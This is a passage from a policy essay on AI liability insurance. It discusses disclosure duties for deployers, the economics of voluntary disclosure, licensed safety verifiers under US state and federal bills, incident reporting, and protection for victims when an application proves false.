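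Supporters of insurance have looked to other sources of money, such as catastrophe bonds. These bonds pass part of an insurer's risk to investors, who lose their money if the disaster happens. They supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and investors won't buy them until someone has assessed the risk. US nuclear power has three layers of protection: about $500 million from ordinary insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear companies collectively, and the government beyond that. Disclosure helps to price the first two layers, but only a political decision can create the government layer.

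### Competition for customers

AI insurers face the same competition that kept cyber insurers' checks light. Suppose one insurer requires a $10,000 test and offers the careful lender cover for $90,000. A competitor asks three questions and quotes $85,000 because it wants to grow. The lender will probably take the cheaper policy. If the competitor has underpriced the risk, it will find out only when the claims arrive, perhaps after several years of winning customers. By then the first insurer may have dropped the test.

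When insurers withdraw from a market, as many are now doing from AI, those that remain can ask deployers for more information. CSIS says the insurance industry is regulating AI "by withdrawal", because insurers are excluding the risk instead of setting standards that a company could meet to get cover. An insurer needs no expertise to write an exclusion, which applies to careful and careless deployers alike.

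Reinsurers could put pressure on many insurers at once. Trout and colleagues say reinsurers take on about half of cyber premiums, and want them to require minimum checks for AI as well. But reinsurers compete with one another, and they tolerated lax underwriting in cyber insurance while business was good.

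## Whether the duty should come from insurers, regulators or statute

A rule that made every insurer ask about AI, or every deployer answer, would protect careful insurers from competitors that ask less. But rules cost money to write, follow and enforce, and a well-known argument in economics implies that safe deployers would disclose even if no rule required it.

### Why safe companies might disclose unasked

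Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that sellers will voluntarily disclose the quality of their goods if they can easily prove it. Buyers take silence as a bad sign, so every seller except the worst gains by disclosing. An applicant for insurance is in a similar position, because it wants the insurer to accept a risk of uncertain quality.

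Suppose five lenders have expected losses of $20,000, $60,000, $100,000, $140,000 and $180,000 a year. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each the average, $100,000, before expenses. If proving its risk costs a lender nothing, the safest lender discloses and pays $20,000. The average for the other four rises to $120,000, so the $60,000 lender discloses too. The next two disclose for the same reason, until only the riskiest lender is silent. The insurer can infer that lender's risk from its silence, so a law requiring all five to disclose would not change what any of them pays.

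The result still holds if proof has a modest cost and the policies are large. With a $10,000 test, the $140,000 lender would pay $150,000 if it disclosed and $160,000 if both it and the riskiest lender stayed silent. But for five shops with losses a tenth as large, the safest would pay $12,000 for its cover and the test, more than the average price of $10,000. It therefore stays silent, and so do the others. Forcing the shops to test would be wasteful, because five tests would cost $50,000, as much as all their premiums combined.

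Insurers know little even about facts that would cost deployers little to disclose, such as which model a deployer uses and what that model can do without approval. Voluntary disclosure fails here because insurers do not treat silence as a bad sign. The Lloyd's underwriters who rated their clients' risk management as adequate often did not know whether those clients tested their AI. A careful applicant gains little by disclosing such facts if the insurer already assumes it is careful or sets the price by revenue alone.

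Some applicants also have no test results to disclose, so those with bad results can stay silent and pass as untested. Take the earlier market of lenders, half with expected losses of $60,000 and half with $180,000, and suppose that half of each group has never run a test. The safe lenders that have tested disclose their results. Of the lenders that stay silent, two-thirds are untested, with an average expected loss of $120,000, and one-third know that they are risky. The insurer charges them all the group's average, $140,000, so a lender with a bad result saves $40,000 by not disclosing it. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

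An applicant has no reason to volunteer a fact that helps only the insurer. A lender that runs a popular model adds to the insurer's accumulation risk, and disclosing this can only raise the lender's premium. The insurer could guess from the lender's silence that the model is popular, but it needs the model's name to add up its exposure across policies.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic about the market. CSIS quotes their prediction that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risk. It probably will, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and its questionnaires were poor for most of that time. There is therefore a good case for compelling deployers to disclose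 facts that cost little to report and that every insurer needs in the same form, but for compelling expensive tests only where the possible losses are large.

### Four ways to impose a duty

| Design | Whom it covers | Cost | Speed of revision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer's own form | That insurer's applicants | Cheap to write, but applicants may face a different form from each insurer | Weeks | The insurer can reduce or refuse claims |
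| A standard form from an industry body | Applicants to every insurer that adopts it | One set of answers serves many insurers | Months | The same, but no insurer has to adopt the form |
| A regulator's minimum schedule | Applicants to every insurer under that regulator | Adds consultation and supervision | A year or more | The regulator can also penalise insurers that do not ask |
| A statute | Whomever the legislature names | Highest, especially if it makes insurance compulsory | Years | The state can also fine deployers |

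Insurers' own forms are the best place to try out questions, since an insurer can drop a useless one at the next renewal. But answers to different insurers' forms aren't comparable, and competition discourages long forms. An industry body could quickly make answers comparable by issuing a standard form. ISO's generative AI exclusions took effect about six months after publication, so ISO could presumably issue a disclosure form at a similar pace. Deployers and brokers should help write the form, because insurers acting alone might prefer questions that help them contest claims.

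A regulator can stop insurers from competing for customers by asking deployers for less information. In the United States, each state supervises its own insurance market, so many regulators would have to act. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) can write model text for them to adopt, as it did in December 2023 for insurers' own use of AI. CSIS notes that no national standard exists for evaluating policyholders' AI. State regulators have less control over the specialist insurers that sell much of the new AI cover. They could reach some of these insurers through the brokers who place the business, because the brokers need a state licence.

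A statute should create the duty to disclose, and a regulator should decide which facts it covers. Only a legislature can bind companies that buy no insurance, but it works too slowly to keep the list of facts up to date. California's SB 813, a law on AI assessors, was before a Senate committee in April 2025, and the governor signed it in September 2026. The state has until January 2028 to write the detailed criteria. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar argument for the federal FRONTIER Act, which would license private assessors instead of writing technical standards into law.

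A deployer can escape any duty attached to voluntary insurance by not buying it. The careful deployer in the first example of adverse selection valued its cover at $35,000 and could buy it for $30,000. If disclosure cost it $6,000 a year, it would be better off without the policy. A deployer with something to hide has a further reason to leave, and one whose policy excludes AI has no reason to disclose anything. Some deployers will keep their cover because their customers demand it. CSIS says businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they have the right cover.

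Compulsory insurance would stop deployers from avoiding disclosure by going uninsured, but it would also let insurers decide who may use AI, because a deployer that couldn't get a policy would have to switch its system off. A general requirement would be premature while insurers are still filing exclusions and the limits on AI policies are low. A requirement makes more sense for a few uses in which a deployer could seriously injure strangers and would be unable to compensate them, provided the government first confirms that insurers will sell the cover.

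### Compulsory insurance for developers

The most detailed recent proposal for compulsory insurance applies to developers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that the US government should require frontier developers to insure their liability. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess the models, with help from outside specialists if necessary, and could write safety rules into their policies.

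The policies would last a year and cover all the developer's operations, and an ordinary model update would not require a new one. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, released a model's weights, or found that a model had abilities beyond those already evaluated. Weil expects insurers to charge more when they cannot tell how risky a model is, which would give developers a financial reason to be open about the risks.

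That incentive is weak for catastrophes. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm and its policy pays up to $1 billion, the public's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the insurer's is only $1 million. The premium therefore reflects 1% of the expected harm. Weil accepts this limit and would keep public oversight of extreme risks. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

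These assessments could help deployers, because what a developer tells its own insurer normally isn't shared with anyone else. If they were public, the lender's insurer could read what another insurer had found in the developer's unpublished tests. Weil compares the duty to insurers' existing filings with state regulators but does not specify who could read the assessments. Publication would also let a competing insurer offer the same developer a quote without paying for its own investigation. Delaying publication until the policy has started would reduce this problem for a year.

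One of Weil's other ideas could work against disclosure. He wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. A developer facing such damages would have a strong reason not to record near misses, unless the law were more lenient toward developers that reported them.

### Licensed verifiers and their bills

Independent verification organizations could serve as private judges of AI safety instead of insurers. They would check whether AI companies meet safety outcomes set by the government. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for a new law. CSIS also recommends these organizations, in a report that Fathom funded.

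| Measure | Who takes part | Legal effect | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Compulsory for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Verifiers report to the government; breaches can cost up to $1 million a day | In two House committees, September 2026 |
| SB 813 (California) | Voluntary for developers and deployers | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm | Signed 9 September 2026 |
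| Public Act 26-100 (Connecticut) | Voluntary, for particular AI deployments | Verification has a defined weight as evidence | Signed 2 June 2026; pilot starts 1 July 2027 |
| House Bill 628 (Ohio) | Companies that seek verification | Courts presume the company is not liable for harms within the verified risk category | In committee, August 2026 |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the developer would publish a redacted copy. One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action in September after the bill's referral on 23 July. The bill will lapse unless Congress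 passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill concerns catastrophic risk, so the lender's insurer would not learn from it how often a model gets dates wrong. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but states could still regulate how deployers use AI. So a state could probably still require deployers to disclose facts to their insurers.

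California's legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August and the governor signed it on 9 September, although Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version that gave certified AI products immunity from civil lawsuits. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. Weil's complaint that a liability shield would encourage companies to do just enough to earn it no longer applies to California.

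The California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 813*, lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor and technology trade associations as opponents. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework the first in the nation in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, though Connecticut's governor had signed a similar law three months earlier. California also passed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

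The California law itself is unlikely to give insurers much information. No company has to hire a verifier, and the verifier's yearly report to the state describes its methods and funding, not its findings about each client, so the lender's insurer would have to ask the lender for the audit. But CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could, without another law, encourage insurers to charge less for verified systems or restore cover they had excluded.

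Connecticut's pilot may be more useful to deployers' insurers because its verifiers will examine particular deployments. The state can license up to five verifiers, and the University of Connecticut will evaluate the results and recommend whether to continue the pilot. The university should ask insurers for claims data so that it can compare verified deployers with similar unverified ones.

### Would companies choose lenient judges?

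Weil's main objection to these laws is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, just as issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that overrated those securities before 2008. CSIS replies that verifiers will need a licence, whereas nobody supervised the rating agencies. It adds that the Connecticut and Ohio measures ban verifiers' staff from holding shares in the companies they verify.

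This reply is not very convincing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission began recognising the leading rating agencies in 1975, but Congress did not give it power to supervise them until 2006, too late to prevent the lenient ratings. A ban on owning shares also leaves the main conflict in place, because the verifier still depends on its client's fees. California forbids payments that depend on the result, but a verifier can still expect a satisfied client to return.

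The FRONTIER Act has a better safeguard. It would require the government to withdraw a verifier's licence if the models that verifier had checked were inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to report faults, but their own mistakes could stay hidden for a long time. If careless verification raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2% a year, a careless verifier would still have a 90% chance of going five years without one.

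The government would therefore have to find poor assessments before they led to harm. Weil argues that a government with the expertise to do this would need private verifiers much less. This goes too far, because a small expert office could recheck one assessment in ten without being able to carry out all ten. The bill would let the government order extra assessments to test a verifier's findings.

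Changing who chooses the verifier would probably help more. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Verifiers chosen and paid by AI deployers have the same conflict of interest, although AI systems are harder to measure than smoke.

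Insurers also need customers, so they too face pressure to be lenient, but they have the advantage of paying for some of their mistakes. If an insurer underestimates how often the lender's agent misinforms borrowers, it will learn this from claims within a few years. For a catastrophe far above the policy limit, the insurer has little more at stake than a verifier, and its managers may have collected several years of bonuses before it happens. Cyber insurers also risked their own money, yet many competed by asking applicants fewer questions. Weil accepts that bearing risk is not enough, and wants insurers to hold adequate capital and policyholders to pay part of each loss.

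For ordinary deployers, the two approaches work best together. The insurer should choose and pay the verifier, and recover the cost through the premium. A regulator could recheck a random sample of the reports so that insurers seeking growth are less likely to hire lenient verifiers.

### What public incident reports would add

A private disclosure gives one insurer information about one applicant. Insurers also need to know how often AI systems fail across the economy, including at companies that don't buy cover. The first of CSIS's four proposals for government action is a database of AI incidents at the standards agency NIST. Schwarcz and Wolff also want governments to help collect such data, as do Trout and colleagues.

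The database would have a voluntary track and a compulsory one. On the voluntary track, companies would report routine failures without their names attached, as pilots do through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The compulsory track would cover severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, which some companies would never report otherwise. Congress would define those incidents, set a reporting deadline, and protect the reports from claimants and public records requests.

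The voluntary track seems likely to need a new law, although CSIS says it does not. The aviation regulator gives pilots leniency in return for reporting, but NIST does not punish AI deployers, so it has no penalties to waive. Other agencies would have to agree to be lenient, and only legislation could stop private claimants from demanding the reports.

The main benefit of the database would be the number of cases it collects. Suppose each deployer has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year that its agent sends customers' documents to strangers. An insurer with 500 policyholders would expect one such event every two years, too few to learn from. Among 100,000 deployers there would be about 100 a year, and the database would receive about 30 reports even if only 30% of deployers took part. A deployer could also learn about a fault in its model from another deployer's report before suffering the same failure.

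Like the aviation reports, those 30 reports would not show how common the failure was. Insurers could help estimate that by pooling the usage figures in their disclosure schedules. The reports also would not replace an applicant's own disclosures, because an insurer could not match an anonymous report to an applicant, and the protection for severe incidents might keep the names in those reports from insurers too.

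CSIS's second proposal would have the NAIC bring state and federal officials together before insurers adopt a new round of exclusions. Verisk confirmed in July that it was considering exclusions for agentic AI. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be and map the losses that no policy covers. It would also set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each line of business, whether their policies cover AI, exclude it or do not mention it. From 2019, Lloyd's similarly required every policy to include or exclude cyber risk expressly.

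Such declarations would make a deployer's own duty easier to meet. A company with five silent policies cannot know which insurers it needs to tell about its AI agent. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. A deployer with silent AI cover might also learn only in court what its policy covers. Some insurers would respond to the deadline by excluding AI, but their customers would at least know to look for cover elsewhere.

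The third proposal is a federal backstop for catastrophes, which Congress would prepare now and activate only once it had enough loss data. In a sketch by Trout and colleagues, a private layer of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions would pay first. Congress could make disclosure a condition of this protection, so that insurers would qualify only if they knew which models their customers ran. The law would need to define a catastrophe precisely to reduce the risk of disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who argued until January 2024 over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

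The fourth proposal is to use licensed verifiers. CSIS wants NIST to help set common standards for them, since a licence means little if each verifier measures something different.

### Protecting injured people from a false application

A person injured by a deployer's AI may go without compensation because of a false answer in the deployer's insurance application, even though they had no part in it. In the United Kingdom, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets a victim claim directly from an insolvent policyholder's insurer, but the insurer can generally still use the defences it had against the policyholder. If the furniture retailer recklessly hid its chatbot's failed safety test and later became insolvent, an injured customer might receive nothing.

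Victims of road accidents have better protection. Under section 151 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, once a victim wins a judgment against an insured driver, the insurer usually has to pay, even if the driver lied to get the policy. Insurers could once avoid this by asking a court, soon after the victim sued, to declare that they could undo the policy. Since November 2019, an insurer has needed that declaration before the accident. It can still claim back from the driver anything it would not otherwise have owed. Many US states also stop motor insurers from undoing compulsory cover at a victim's expense after an accident, though often only up to the legal minimum.

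The United Kingdom has already extended this approach to some AI. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims of accidents the car causes while driving itself, and can then pursue the manufacturer. If the policyholder failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety, the insurer may refuse to pay for the policyholder's own injuries. It must still compensate other victims, but can seek repayment from the policyholder.

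The same rule could apply to a deployer's false or missing disclosures. In the earlier example, the retailer's careless failure to mention the test reduced the insurer's payment on a £1 million claim to £625,000. Under a victim-protection rule, the insurer would have to pay the customer the full £1 million and then recover £375,000 from the retailer. If the retailer could not pay, the insurer would bear the loss, so it would have a strong reason to check important answers before selling the policy.

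Compulsory insurance does not by itself protect victims when an insurer voids a policy. British employers must insure against injuries to their staff, but the law does not stop an insurer from voiding that policy because the application was false. A separate clause would have to guarantee victims a minimum amount of cover that the insurer cannot withdraw after an injury. Insurers would raise premiums to pay for this guarantee, and some might leave the market if the minimum were too high. The guarantee could begin with bodily injury and leave out business customers' losses, since those customers can ask for proof of cover before they sign a contract.

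The rule would also weaken one penalty for lying. A deployer with few assets has little to fear from an insurer's demand for repayment, and it would know that its victims would be paid anyway. The law would therefore need a separate penalty for deliberate falsehoods. The United Kingdom has one for drivers who lie to obtain a certificate of motor insurance.
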